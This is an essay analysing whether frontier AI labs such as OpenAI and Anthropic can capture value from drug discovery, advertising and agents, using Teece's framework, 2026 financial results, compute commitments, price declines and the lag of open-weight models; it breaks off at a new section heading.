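# Can frontier AI labs capture value from drug discovery, advertising and agent products?

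## What does it take to earn money from an AI model?

OpenAI and Anthropic train large AI models and sell the use of them. These models are programs that have learned from enormous quantities of text, images and code, and can write, answer questions, produce software and carry out tasks. OpenAI's best-known product is the chat assistant ChatGPT, and Anthropic's is Claude. Both companies are frontier labs, meaning they train the most capable general-purpose models. Google and Meta train such models too, but they first built platforms with billions of users and very large advertising businesses. Independent labs are those without an older platform business, chiefly OpenAI and Anthropic.

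The independent labs earn money mainly by selling access to their models. They are now moving into drug discovery, advertising and agents, which are AI systems that use software, websites and accounts to carry out tasks for a user. Established firms, or incumbents, already have the customers in all three markets. Novo Nordisk is one of the incumbents in medicines, Google and Meta are the largest in advertising, and Apple, Google and Microsoft own much of the software that agents have to work through.

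### Creating value and keeping it

Economists distinguish value creation, the total benefit a product brings to everyone involved, from value capture, the share of that benefit a firm keeps as profit. For example, an AI tool might save a law firm $100 of a lawyer's time by checking a contract, using $2 of compute (chips and data-centre capacity). Each contract then creates $98 of value. A seller with no competitors might charge $60, keeping $58 as profit and leaving the law firm $40 better off.

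Then a second company offers a tool that works just as well. It charges $50, the first seller drops to $40, and they keep undercutting each other until the price is close to $2, because at any higher price either seller could gain customers by charging less. The tool still saves as much time, but the law firms now keep practically all of the $98, and neither seller earns back its development costs. This process, in which rival products become so alike that buyers choose on price, is called commoditisation.

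Now suppose that law firms will only use a checking tool that works inside their existing document program, and that the program's owner admits only one. The two sellers have to compete for the slot, so the owner can pay the winner slightly more than $2 a contract, charge the law firms $60, and keep nearly all of the $58 that the first seller used to earn, even though the owner invented nothing.

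### Teece's account of who profits

The economist David Teece gave the standard explanation of such outcomes in *Profiting From Technological Innovation* (1986). An inventor profits when the invention is hard for rivals to imitate. When it is easy to imitate, the profit tends to go to whoever owns the scarce resources needed to bring it to paying customers, such as factories, sales channels or repair services. Teece called these complementary assets.

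How the argument applies depends on conditions that Teece sets out in his later revision, *Capturing Value From Technological Innovation*. One is how strongly an innovation is protected from imitation, which he calls the appropriability regime. Protection is tight for the formula of Coca-Cola syrup, which the company can keep secret while selling the drink in every shop, and loose for the simplex algorithm, a mathematical method for planning problems that anyone can use after reading a description. Teece regards tight protection as the exception. Competitors can often design around a patent at modest cost, although patents give new chemical products considerable protection.

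While producers are still competing over a product's design, volumes are small and nobody gains much from owning a specialised factory. Once buyers settle on a dominant design, as they did with the Model T Ford, producers compete on price instead, and access to complementary assets becomes critical.

The last condition is the kind of asset the invention needs. Generic assets, such as the equipment that makes running shoes, serve many purposes, and an inventor can hire them on fair terms. With a specialised asset, either the asset depends on the invention or the invention depends on the asset, but not both. A cospecialised asset and the invention depend on each other. Mazda's rotary engine, for example, needed repair shops equipped for it, and those shops needed Mazda's engine. An inventor cannot easily rent specialised or cospecialised assets, because somebody has to make an investment that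 becomes worthless if the partnership fails. If incumbents completely control a specialised asset and the invention is easy to copy, Teece allows that they could take all of the profit.

He therefore advises inventors to license the invention and leave the rest to others when protection is strong and the assets are generic. If protection is weak and the assets are specialised, he recommends owning the critical ones, or taking a minority stake if cash is short, because a partner under contract may learn the technology and become a better-placed rival.

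Teece's main example of an inventor that lost is EMI, a British records and electronics company. Its engineer Godfrey Hounsfield developed the CAT scanner, which EMI began selling in the United States in 1973. The machine was far more sophisticated than anything hospitals normally ran, so buyers needed training and servicing that EMI could not provide and was slow to see the need for. Competitors could take the scanner apart and copy its essential features, and two of them, General Electric and Technicare, already had the service capability and a reputation among hospitals. General Electric began taking orders in 1976. In 1977 the US government started to require approval for such expensive purchases, which severely cut the market. Technicare had taken the lead from EMI by 1978, and General Electric soon passed them both. In 1979, the year Hounsfield shared the Nobel Prize, the collapse of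 the scanner business forced EMI into a rescue by Thorn Electrical Industries. EMI kept receiving royalties, but most of the profit went to the imitators. Teece thinks a partnership with a company like Siemens could probably have saved the business.

Universal Oil Products could make a living as a specialist research firm, developing refining processes for the petroleum industry, because those processes were well protected from imitation. Teece explains how such protection works using the neighbouring petrochemical industry, where courts enforce process patents fairly easily. The processes also rely on catalysts whose key properties come from their physical structure, and analysing a catalyst does not show competitors how to make it. A licensee that breaks its contract risks losing its catalyst supply and perhaps having to close its plant. Plants are not especially tailored to one inventor's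 process, so the inventor does not need to own one.

Medicines fall between these cases. Merck received a patent on the antibiotic streptomycin in 1948, but rivals could sometimes make a similar drug outside a patent by changing a single molecule. American drug companies responded by giving up licensing, keeping production to themselves and building sales forces to visit prescribing doctors.

### Where AI models fit

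Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj applied Teece's scheme to AI in *Old Moats for New Models* in 2024. Patents protect models poorly, and Google researchers described the transformer, the design behind most large language models, in a freely available paper in 2017. Secrecy works better, because labs can keep a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, to themselves, and much of the skill of training is know-how that staff carry in their heads. The three economists judged protection tight for the time being but expected it to loosen as engineers change jobs. In the long run they expected a few companies to dominate through complementary assets, including computing capacity, the systems that serve models to users, and training data that nobody else can get.

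Those assets keep out other model makers, but they do little to help a lab earn money from a medicine, which requires clinical trials, approvals and a sales force. Azoulay and colleagues themselves give the example of insulin, which Eli Lilly and Novo Nordisk still dominate through brand and distribution more than two decades after the patents on their formulations expired.

*Going Headless?* (2026) similarly argues that firms building AI products for particular industries have the strongest case for owning cospecialised assets when a frontier model can closely approximate their product with ordinary prompting. The same reasoning applies to a lab once a rival's model can do what its own does, and that rival may be an open-weight model, one whose trained parameters anybody can download and run. Teece, however, was writing about single products, whereas a general-purpose model is used in thousands.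 A lab can be protected from rivals in one market but not in another, so each market has to be analysed separately.

### Holding on to customers

In software, the decisive complementary asset is usually a hold over customers. Distribution is a firm's existing means of reaching them, such as an app with a billion users or a sales force, and a company without it pays to use another firm's. Peterson (2026), in *Is the business of frontier AI companies selling tokens?*, cites reports that cloud companies' marketplaces carried 47% of Anthropic's revenue in 2025 and took about 16% of those sales in fees.

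A switching cost is what a customer loses by changing supplier, such as the expense of retraining staff and rebuilding software. In Morningstar's *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky*, the analyst Harrison Rolfes argues that Anthropic has to embed itself in its customers' work until leaving becomes almost impossible. In Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026), the technology executive Matt Rogers called the risk of businesses moving to cheaper models "existential". If he is right, Anthropic has not yet made leaving that difficult.

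A default is the option a user gets by doing nothing, like the search engine already set in a new phone's browser. Most people never change it, so it is worth paying to be the default. Bundling means selling several products for one price. If an office-software company adds an AI assistant to a package its customers already buy, a lab's own assistant has to be good enough to justify a second bill.

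### How a lab gets paid

OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar (2026), in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*, listed the company's sources of income and the ones it hopes to add. The oldest are subscriptions and metered use. Under metering, a customer pays for each token, a fragment of a word that the model reads or writes, so income depends on usage, as does the damage from a price war. Hu (2026), in *OpenAI offers AI for chip design, touts cost advantage over open-source*, reported Friar's account of an 80% price cut on Luna, one of OpenAI's cheaper models, which helped raise usage roughly tenfold. That is about twice the revenue from ten times as many tokens, so whether profit rose depends on what each token costs to serve.

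A subscription charges a flat fee, so the lab profits most from the subscribers who use the product least. Inquisitr's *ChatGPT Wallet lets AI agents shop and pay for Pro users* (2026) reports that ChatGPT had nearly 100 million paying users at the end of September 2026, or about one for every twelve of the 1.2 billion people who use it every week. OpenAI has added usage-based charges to its workplace subscriptions, so that heavy users cover more of their cost.

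Advertising earns money from the other eleven by charging advertisers. That revenue can come quickly. Peterson notes that in under six weeks, OpenAI's trial passed a run rate of $100 million, which is recent revenue scaled up to twelve months.

Transaction fees have proved harder to earn. A lab that helps a user buy something could take a cut of the sale, as a marketplace does. OpenAI launched a feature called Instant Checkout in autumn 2025 and soon moved away from it. In November 2026 it introduced ChatGPT Wallet, which lets its agents pay by card once the user approves the purchase. *What ChatGPT Wallet means for OpenAI's revenue* (Owen, 2026) cites a CNBC report that OpenAI takes no cut at first. OpenAI also depends on shops' permission, which is a complementary asset in Teece's sense and belongs to the shops. In *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026), OpenAI asks businesses to check that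 their websites do not block agents by accident, but some shops block them on purpose.

Finally, a lab can ask for a share in outcomes. The modest version is a fee for each completed task. According to The Information's *OpenAI Starts Letting Some Customers Pay Only When the AI Works*, some major OpenAI customers can now pay only when the AI finishes a job, such as handling a support request. This moves the risk of failure to the lab and ties the price to the customer's saving, but it doesn't protect the lab from competitors. In the contract example, a fee of $20 for each correctly checked contract would fall just as fast once the second seller arrived.

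The ambitious approach is to claim a share of the customer's later sales. *OpenAI's finance chief just dropped some hints* quotes an example Friar gave on a company podcast. If a drug developed with licensed OpenAI technology takes off, "we get a licensed portion of all its sales". The Decoder's *OpenAI clarifies it won't claim ownership of user discoveries* reports that, after some alarm among users, the OpenAI researcher Kevin Weil explained that this meant partnerships with large organisations and that OpenAI would not claim individuals' discoveries.

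An AI lab has a claim on revenue from a partner's product only if it can negotiate one. Peterson describes a collaboration in which OpenAI's GPT-5 proposed experiments for making proteins and the biotechnology company Ginkgo ran them in its automated laboratory. The partners reported a 40% cut in the production cost of one protein system. Ginkgo now sells a product based on the work. Neither company has published terms that would give OpenAI a royalty.

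### The three markets compared

Independent labs hold a different share of the scarce asset in each market. In advertising, OpenAI already has part of it through ChatGPT's audience. In drug discovery, independent labs have almost none of it. With agents, ownership is split among so many firms that a lab needs permission from several of them to complete one task.

| Market | Who pays | Scarce asset | Who owns it | Time until revenue |
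|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug discovery | Drug companies; later, the health systems and insurers that buy the medicine | Clinical trials, approvals, patents on molecules, sales forces | Mostly drug companies such as Novo Nordisk | Software fees at once; a share of sales after a decade or more |
| Advertising | Advertisers | Users' attention, advertiser relationships, data on who buys | Mostly Google and Meta; OpenAI has a large audience | Weeks for a first trial; years to reach the incumbents' scale |
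| Agents | Consumers and employers; possibly shops | Default positions, access to accounts and company data, permission to act | Makers of devices and workplace software, shops, employers | Subscriptions at once; no cut of Wallet purchases so far |

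## What do the accounts of Anthropic and OpenAI show?

Anthropic published detailed accounts in autumn 2026 because US law requires companies to do so before selling shares to the public. OpenAI has filed only a confidential draft, so its results come from journalists who saw figures meant for investors. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic had revenue of $17.0 billion and came close to breaking even. OpenAI had revenue of $10 billion and an operating loss of $10.9 billion before counting some costs.

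### Anthropic's stock-market listing

Anthropic filed its prospectus on 26 October with accounts up to the end of June, and added unaudited third-quarter accounts in an amendment on 2 November. On 20 November Anthropic (2026) announced that it had completed the sale of 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, for about $93.5 billion. Chip makers and data-centre operators, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, agreed to buy another $26 billion of shares privately. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Open 34% Above IPO Price as Prospectus Details Infrastructure Commitments* (2026) reports that the shares opened at $111.50 on 19 November, which valued the company at about $2.01 trillion. That is roughly 30 times its annualised third-quarter revenue.

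Investors are therefore paying mostly for profits that Anthropic has yet to earn. The research firm PitchBook (2026) estimated that even the $965 billion valuation of May 2026 implied gross margins of 40% to 50% and revenue of $345 billion to $450 billion in 2030. At the opening price, Anthropic's valuation was more than double that of May.

Outside shareholders have little say in how Anthropic pursues profits. Under the structure in its *Form S-1* (2026), the seven founders hold 50.1% of the general vote through a single special share, and a trust with no financial stake can elect most of the board.

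### Revenue and operating profit

Anthropic's revenue was $4.6 billion in 2025 and $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026. Its third-quarter revenue was higher than in the first half, but quarterly growth slowed from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). Price cuts and discounts reduced the third quarter's increase by about $600 million.

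For every $100 of revenue in the first half, Anthropic spent about $55 on compute and infrastructure, $19 on staff, and $19 on sales, marketing and partnerships (Franzen, 2026, *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT*). The last figure probably includes the fees it pays to cloud companies. Other costs came to about $11, so it lost $4 on its operations.

Anthropic had a poor first quarter but made an operating profit of $974 million in the second. In the third quarter it made an operating loss of $567 million. Anthropic attributed the loss to $5.0 billion of compute rented at short notice, which costs far more than capacity under multi-year contracts, and to a $2.0 billion non-cash charge for matching employees' donations to charity (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*).

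Anthropic prefers to quote its adjusted operating margin, which excludes share-based pay and the non-cash donations. That margin was 10% in the first half, and fell from 19% in the second quarter to 15% in the third. The amended filing supersedes lower third-quarter figures that circulated before it, $16.8 billion of revenue and an 11% margin. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) attributes the 11% margin to Bloomberg.

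Leaving out the donations is reasonable if they are a one-off. Leaving out pay in shares is harder to justify, because employees would presumably want more cash without it, and each new share reduces the other shareholders' portion of the company. Counting pay in shares as a cost, but not the donations, lowers Anthropic's third-quarter margin to about 8%.

### Why the net loss is so large

Anthropic's net loss for the first half was $80.7 billion, about five times its revenue. Franzen attributes about $72.4 billion of that loss to changes in the accounting value of convertible notes and similar instruments, which did not involve spending cash.

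A convertible note is a loan that the lender can exchange for shares. Suppose an investor lends a company $100 and can exchange the loan for a fixed number of shares, currently worth $100. If the company's value triples, those shares are worth $300. Under some accounting treatments, the company must then record that it owes $300 and report a $200 loss, even though no cash has left the company. Anthropic's reported loss therefore grows as investors value the company more highly.

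These revaluations also caused $21.9 billion of the $23.3 billion net loss in the third quarter. They don't measure whether selling AI models is profitable, but existing shareholders do own a smaller part of the company after lenders convert their loans into shares worth more than the loans.

Anthropic's cash flow looks better than either measure of its profit. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports that the company's operations brought in $3.93 billion in the first half, and it spent only $482 million on equipment and other long-lived assets. Franzen adds that the timing of customers' payments and suppliers' bills partly explains the inflow, so some of it may reverse.

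### The ratio of revenue to compute cost

Anthropic also reports what it calls compute efficiency, which is revenue divided by spending on compute and infrastructure. The ratio was 0.69 in the last quarter of 2025, when the company had $2.0 billion of revenue and spent about $3.0 billion on compute. By the second quarter of 2026 it was 2.08, with $11.6 billion of revenue and $5.6 billion of compute spending.

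In the third quarter it fell back to 1.72, according to Sacra's *Anthropic*, a research firm's profile of the company. Short-term commitments made up about half of that quarter's compute bill. Anthropic told investors that it had at times wanted more capacity than cloud providers would supply. A company that is short of compute earns a lot of revenue per machine until it has to rent more at a high price, so the second quarter may make the business look better than it is.

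Sacra warns against reading the ratio as a gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of serving customers, because the spending covers more than customers' requests. Anthropic also uses its capacity for research, for developing models and for its own work with Claude, so the ratio very likely includes the cost of training new models. Training is more like research spending than a direct cost of serving customers, because a lab could stop training and still serve them, at least until they left for a rival's newer model.

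The ratio still gives a rough estimate of the gross margin. If all compute spending counted as a cost of serving customers, the margin would have been 52% in the second quarter and 42% in the third. Excluding training compute would raise these margins, perhaps by a lot. Including cloud marketplace fees would lower them by about eight points, if the marketplaces still handle roughly half of sales and take the 16% cut that Peterson cites for 2025.

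Before the accounts were public, PitchBook estimated a second-quarter gross margin of about 44%. That is almost exactly the margin you get by counting all compute and marketplace fees as costs of serving customers, so the estimate looks cautious. Without a split between training and serving, nobody outside the company can tell how much of the $5.6 billion would have disappeared if Anthropic had stopped building new models.

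### OpenAI's third quarter

OpenAI's third-quarter revenue was $10 billion, almost 50% more than in the second quarter and nearly three times the figure a year earlier. *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026) collects the reports from The Information, Bloomberg and the Wall Street Journal. The Journal's reporter saw documents showing an adjusted operating margin of -109%, compared with -150% in the second quarter.

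A margin of -109% means that OpenAI spent $2.09 for each dollar of revenue. The margin improved because revenue grew by a larger percentage than costs. The loss still rose from $10.1 billion to $10.9 billion, because revenue went up by $3.3 billion between the two quarters and adjusted costs by $4.1 billion.

| $ billion | Anthropic, Q1 2026 | Anthropic, Q2 | Anthropic, Q3 | OpenAI, Q2 | OpenAI, Q3 |
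|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 4.7 | 11.6 | 17.0 | 6.7 | 10.0 |
| Compute and infrastructure | 3.4 | 5.6 | 9.9 | – | – |
| Operating result | -1.7 | 1.0 | -0.6 | – | – |
| Adjusted operating result | about -0.6 | about 2.2 | 2.5 | -10.1 | -10.9 |
| Adjusted operating margin | about -12% | 19% | 15% | -150% | -109% |

*Anthropic's first-quarter costs and results are differences between its published totals. Dashes mark items missing from the press reports on OpenAI.*

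Part of the difference between the companies probably comes from their customers. Anthropic sells mainly to businesses that pay for what they use. Most of OpenAI's users pay nothing, but answering their questions uses compute. OpenAI may also be spending more on training, but the reported figures do not show how much of the difference comes from each.

OpenAI told its investors that it ended September with roughly $50 billion of annualised revenue. That is hard to reconcile with its revenue of $10 billion for the quarter, which annualises to only $40 billion. If the $50 billion is September's revenue multiplied by twelve, September brought in about $4.2 billion, and July and August averaged $2.9 billion. September's revenue would then have been more than 40% above the average of the two previous months. That is conceivable for a company whose sales rose by almost half in a quarter, but it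 would be a steep increase.

No accounting standard defines a run rate, so a company can annualize its best week instead of its last month. Sacra estimates that Anthropic's run rate was $80 billion at the end of October. Its annualized third-quarter revenue was $68 billion. Run rates are useful for seeing the direction of a fast-growing company, but revenue from a finished quarter is a safer basis for comparison.

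### Gross and net revenue

Even finished quarters are not quite comparable, because the two labs record sales through cloud companies differently. The method depends on who counts as the seller. If it is the lab, the lab books the whole price as revenue and the cloud company's fee as a cost (gross accounting). If it is the cloud company, the lab books only what the cloud company passes on to it (net accounting).

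If a customer spends $100 on a model through a marketplace that keeps $16, and the compute costs $50, the lab makes $34 under both gross and net accounting. Gross accounting counts the full $100 as revenue, which gives a margin of 34% and a revenue-to-compute ratio of 2.0. Net accounting subtracts the marketplace's share, which gives revenue of $84, a margin of 40% and a ratio of about 1.7. Gross accounting therefore makes a company look bigger but less profitable in percentage terms.

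Anthropic counts sales through its cloud partners as revenue, while OpenAI counts only its share of some partner sales, as Dina reports from TechCrunch. Before the prospectus was public, Futurum Group analysts expected regulators and large investors to scrutinize Anthropic's choice (*Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*). Fried (2026) reports in *The biggest surprises in Anthropic's IPO* that nearly half of Anthropic's first-half revenue came through the marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft.

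With a 16% fee on half of its sales, net accounting would cut Anthropic's third-quarter revenue from $17.0 billion to about $15.6 billion, and its ratio from 1.72 to about 1.6. Anthropic would still be more than 50% ahead of OpenAI. Putting OpenAI's sales on a gross basis might change the comparison more. If its partners pass on only a small part of what customers pay them, total spending on OpenAI's models could be well above $10 billion a quarter. Calculating that total would require both the partners' sales and OpenAI's share of them.

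The net figure is the relevant measure of value capture because the lab never keeps the cloud companies' fees. These companies also sell the labs much of their compute, so they earn money twice on many sales. Google and Microsoft now also own Anthropic shares.

### Commitments to buy compute

Anthropic's October filing left the total of its compute commitments blank. Tully added up seven contracts described in the filing and got $630 billion, of which Anthropic could not cancel 70%, or $441 billion. The final prospectus gives $900.9 billion for all purchase commitments and leases, nearly all of it for compute and infrastructure. This figure is higher mainly because it is a complete total, including leases that have yet to start, and not because Anthropic signed $270 billion of new contracts in three weeks. By the company's own count, the total was already $895.4 billion on 2 November.

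The 2 November total is the only one for which we know how much of this Anthropic could escape. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026) reports that $213.8 billion is in arrangements that Anthropic can end, or that start only when certain conditions are met. The other $682 billion or so, about three-quarters, looks firm. Some contracts are take-or-pay, meaning that Anthropic owes the money even if it does not use the machines. The total excludes a further $150 billion to $175 billion of likely payments that have no fixed dollar amount.

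Anthropic may pay SpaceX up to $120.5 billion for compute through 2029, but either side can end the deal with 90 days' notice. Anthropic can therefore give up the capacity at little cost, but SpaceX, which owns Anthropic's competitor xAI, can also withdraw it.

Anthropic's existing contracts require it to pay about $70.7 billion in the twelve months after September 2026, slightly more than a year of revenue at the third quarter's pace. It expects to pay a total of $451.6 billion before the end of 2030, or about $106 billion a year. To keep compute at 58% of revenue, its share in the third quarter, Anthropic would need revenue to average about $183 billion a year over that period, 2.7 times the third-quarter pace. This calculation is crude because some of the payments are for equipment that will last several years and Anthropic will surely sign more contracts.

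Anthropic's customers have committed to spend far less than Anthropic has committed to spend on compute. Sacra estimates that Anthropic has $13.8 billion in contracted revenue it has yet to record, equal to about two months of the compute payments scheduled for the coming year. Most customers pay by use and can leave at any time.

Anthropic held about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September, and the share sales added about $118 billion before fees. Together these would cover more than half of what falls due by 2030. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that the company plans around a growth scenario near the 10th percentile, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026). This means he expects to do better than the plan about nine times in ten. Those odds depend on the underlying forecast, and a forecast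 based on a period of tenfold growth may not allow for a price war.

Anthropic's compute contracts would make a price war more dangerous, because the company would owe most of the payments even if its sales fell. A seller with idle machines it has already paid for has a reason to accept almost any price above the cost of electricity, and a rival with similar contracts would be in the same position.

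### Where the money comes from today

Anthropic earned $26.3 billion, or 79% of its revenue, from metered use in the first nine months of 2026, and the remaining $6.9 billion from subscriptions. Over the twelve months to September, about 11,900 customers who each spent at least $100,000 supplied 74% of revenue, and some 40 million smaller customers supplied the rest. The five largest customers accounted for about a quarter of revenue in the nine months. Anthropic estimates that 5% to 7% of its revenue came from customers who were breaking its rules, so enforcing them would reduce its sales.

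Drug discovery barely shows up in these figures. Sacra finds no separately disclosed, commercially significant revenue from scientific research at Anthropic. Even a successful drug would take time to add revenue. A 5% royalty on a medicine with sales of $10 billion a year would bring in $500 million, less than 1% of Anthropic's revenue at the third-quarter pace. It would be a larger share of profit, about 5% of the adjusted operating result, because a royalty needs hardly any compute.

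Anthropic earns nothing from advertising because it has promised to keep Claude ad-free. OpenAI's advertising trial passed a $100 million run rate in its first weeks, equal to 0.2% of the $50 billion that OpenAI reported for September.

Agents are already part of both companies' main business. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, reads files, writes code and runs tests, using tokens at every step. Neither company's published figures separate agents from other use, but Bloomberg's sources said OpenAI's push into agents was one reason its revenue jumped. Most of this income comes from selling tokens to people at work, who buy more of them when an agent is more useful. Agents that shop or run errands for consumers do not yet earn a comparable income.

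## How long does a lead in model quality last?

A customer who pays Anthropic or OpenAI by the token can move to any other model that does the same job, so a lab can charge well above its costs only while its model does something the others cannot. Such a lead lasts for months, whether researchers measure it by how fast the price of a given ability falls once one model has it or by how long an open-weight model takes to reach the same score.

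### The price of a fixed level of ability

Labs keep replacing the models on their price lists, so the lists do not directly show how fast the price of a given level of ability falls. Epoch AI, a research group, measures this by choosing a benchmark (a standard set of test questions) and a score on it, such as GPT-4's score on GPQA Diamond, an exam in PhD-level science. It then goes through models in order of release and notes each one that reaches the score at a lower price than any earlier model did. A line fitted through those prices gives the annual rate of decline.

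GPT-4 set the score in March 2023, at a price of $37.50 per million tokens. GPT-4 Turbo matched it for $15 that November, Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku for $0.50 in March 2024, and Microsoft's Phi 4 for $0.12 in December 2024. On the fitted line, the price falls 40-fold a year. Across six benchmarks and a range of scores, Epoch found that prices fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, with a median of 50-fold. The steepest falls began after January 2024, and Epoch was unsure whether they would last.

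These numbers are probably too high. Epoch AI priced tokens rather than finished answers, and it left out reasoning models, which write out long reasoning before they answer. A model that charges half as much per token but writes ten times as many is five times as expensive to use. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) acknowledges this weakness and adds that contamination, where a model has seen the test questions in training, may have distorted the estimate.

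*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) calculates the price of running each model on a whole benchmark by multiplying its token price by the number of tokens it used. By this measure, the price of reaching a given score fell 5- to 10-fold a year between April 2024 and November 2025.

Epoch's latest estimate is slightly higher. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) finds that the cost of achieving a given score on five benchmarks, covering mathematics, science and games of skill, has fallen about 47% a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. Its summary, *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026), gives an extreme example. An OpenAI model from the o3 series, released in January 2025, scored 75% on GPQA Diamond at about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score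 at about 0.04 cents a question.

| Estimate | Period | What it prices | Annual fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, first estimate | 2021 to early 2025 | Tokens, without reasoning models | 9- to 900-fold, median 50-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues | April 2024 to November 2025 | A complete benchmark run | 5- to 10-fold |
| Roodman | Since 2023 | The cheapest way to reach a score | 13-fold |

If the two later estimates are right, the market price of a new ability halves every three to five months.

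A falling price need not hurt the seller if costs fall as fast. Gundlach and colleagues tried to separate the effect of falling costs on prices from the effect of competition. Any hosting company can run an open-weight model, so hosts cannot charge much more than their machines cost them, and the price trend for those models mostly reflects technical progress. Prices for closed models, whose weights the labs keep private, fell somewhat faster. The difference roughly measures how much competition reduced the labs' margins. It was smaller than the effect of better algorithms, which alone cut prices about 3-fold a year.

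The management professor Michael Watkins gives competition a much bigger role. In *AI keeps getting cheaper. Your bill keeps going up* (2026), he argues that competition drives the price falls and increasingly comes from Chinese open-weight models. The measurements up to 2025 are evidence against his view, but they end before the price cuts of autumn 2026.

### How far behind the open-weight models are

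*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the time from the first day a publicly available closed model reached a score to the day a developer published the weights of a model with the same score. The scores come from the Progress Index, which the testing firm Artificial Analysis uses to compare models from different years.

The leading open-weight model at the start of December 2026 was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese lab Moonshot. When Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, Kimi matched Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 with a lag of 64 days. Moonshot had been selling access to Kimi since 23 October, so customers had an alternative to Fable 5.1 after about 52 days. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days because no better open-weight model had come out. By that date, Claude Fable 5.2 led the index with 368 points to Kimi's 337.

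The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, came out 175 days behind. Among earlier releases, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind, and Moonshot's previous model, Kimi K3, was 95 days behind. The lag has varied for more than two years without a clear trend.

Open-weight models made their big improvement earlier. On a combined scale from the research firm SemiAnalysis, Meta's Llama-2-70B scored 39.9 against 75.7 for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. By December 2024, DeepSeek V3 was within two points of GPT-4o. This trend will not necessarily continue until the gap disappears. Dborin's *Prediction* forecast that an open-weight model would reach the frontier on 3 December 2026, but Raschka measured a gap of 93 days on that date.

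Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had trailed the frontier by an average of four months since January. The average gap was 8 points on Epoch's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. That is about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Mozilla also found a four-month lag for Chinese models, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*.

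The lag is longer in some fields. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists estimates of six to seven months in cybersecurity and about seven months on a test of assembling IKEA furniture from photographs. The lag is also longer on private tests, which developers cannot see. Across 17 benchmarks, *How far behind are open models?* puts open-weight models four to six months behind on public tests and eight to ten months behind on private ones. Developers can train towards a public test, deliberately or by accident. A company's own work is more like a private test, so I expect buyers to notice the longer lag.

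Kimi's first weeks show how quickly the rankings change. In October it scored 55 on Artificial Analysis's other scale, the Intelligence Index (Willison, 2026, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*). It was ahead of Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon, all at 53, and 3 points behind Claude Opus 5.5. By 4 December it trailed the top closed models by 11 to 12 points (EconoTimes, 2026, *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level*). The closed labs had released new models in the meantime. A lab therefore has to rebuild its lead over open-weight models several times a year.

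### Distillation

Rivals catch up partly through distillation, which means training one model on another's output. A developer sends the stronger model many problems, collects its answers and any reasoning it writes out, and trains a smaller model to reproduce them. The smaller model needs less compute per answer. A lab can distill its own best model to make a version that costs less to run, and a competitor can distill any model whose output it can obtain.

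Distillation weakens the protection that Azoulay and colleagues saw in secrecy. A lab can keep its weights private, but a competitor can distill the model using only the outputs the lab sells.

Distillation may also explain why prices have fallen faster for the most capable models than for the least capable. Gundlach and colleagues grouped models by their score on GPQA Diamond and found that prices fell 31-fold a year in the top group but only 1.7-fold in the bottom one. They suggest that developers of the more capable models may rely more on distillation, or on designs that run only part of a model for each token.

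Epoch noted in February 2026 that heavily distilled models seem more brittle, and that they do better on benchmarks than their general ability warrants. It also expects that models below a certain size cannot be strong general agents, however good the teacher model. Both points suggest that benchmark scores overstate how far the cheaper models have caught up.

A competitor also can't get everything it needs by buying output. *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), from the AI research newsletter Interconnects, describes an area where closed labs could dominate, possibly by training continuously on feedback from their own users. Only a lab with many users has that feedback, which makes it a complementary asset in Teece's sense. A lab's lead would last longer wherever such feedback matters.

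### The labs cut their own prices

The best closed models also compete with cheaper models from the same labs. *AI agents* (2026), eChai Ventures' guide for company founders, gives two examples from autumn 2026. In September, OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Sol and said that it nearly matched GPT-6 Astra at a fifth of the price. In October, Anthropic released Claude Haiku 5.5, which is about 75% cheaper to run than Haiku 4.5. OpenAI also made the 80% cut on Luna that Friar described.

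When Kimi K3.1 Pro arrived, it was no cheaper than GPT-6.1 Sol. Both cost $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, according to Willison, while Claude Opus 5.5 cost twice as much. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro* also reports that the model used 150 million output tokens to complete the Intelligence Index, against a median of 87 million for comparable models, so a customer pays for about 70% more output than with the median model. Since November, however, any hosting company has been free to run Kimi and undercut Moonshot's price.

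Google has also been competing on price with its models. In November 2026 the same testing firm found that, as a coding agent, the new Gemini 4 Neon performed about as well as Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 at roughly half the cost per task.

The economist Alex Tabarrok (2026) argues in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly* that the threat from open-weight models is smaller than it looks, because frontier labs keep cutting prices at every level of performance while also improving their best models. This is a good argument about market share, and Kimi's price supports it. It is less reassuring about profit, since a lab that keeps a customer by charging a fifth as much has passed most of the benefit on to that customer.

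### Do customers switch?

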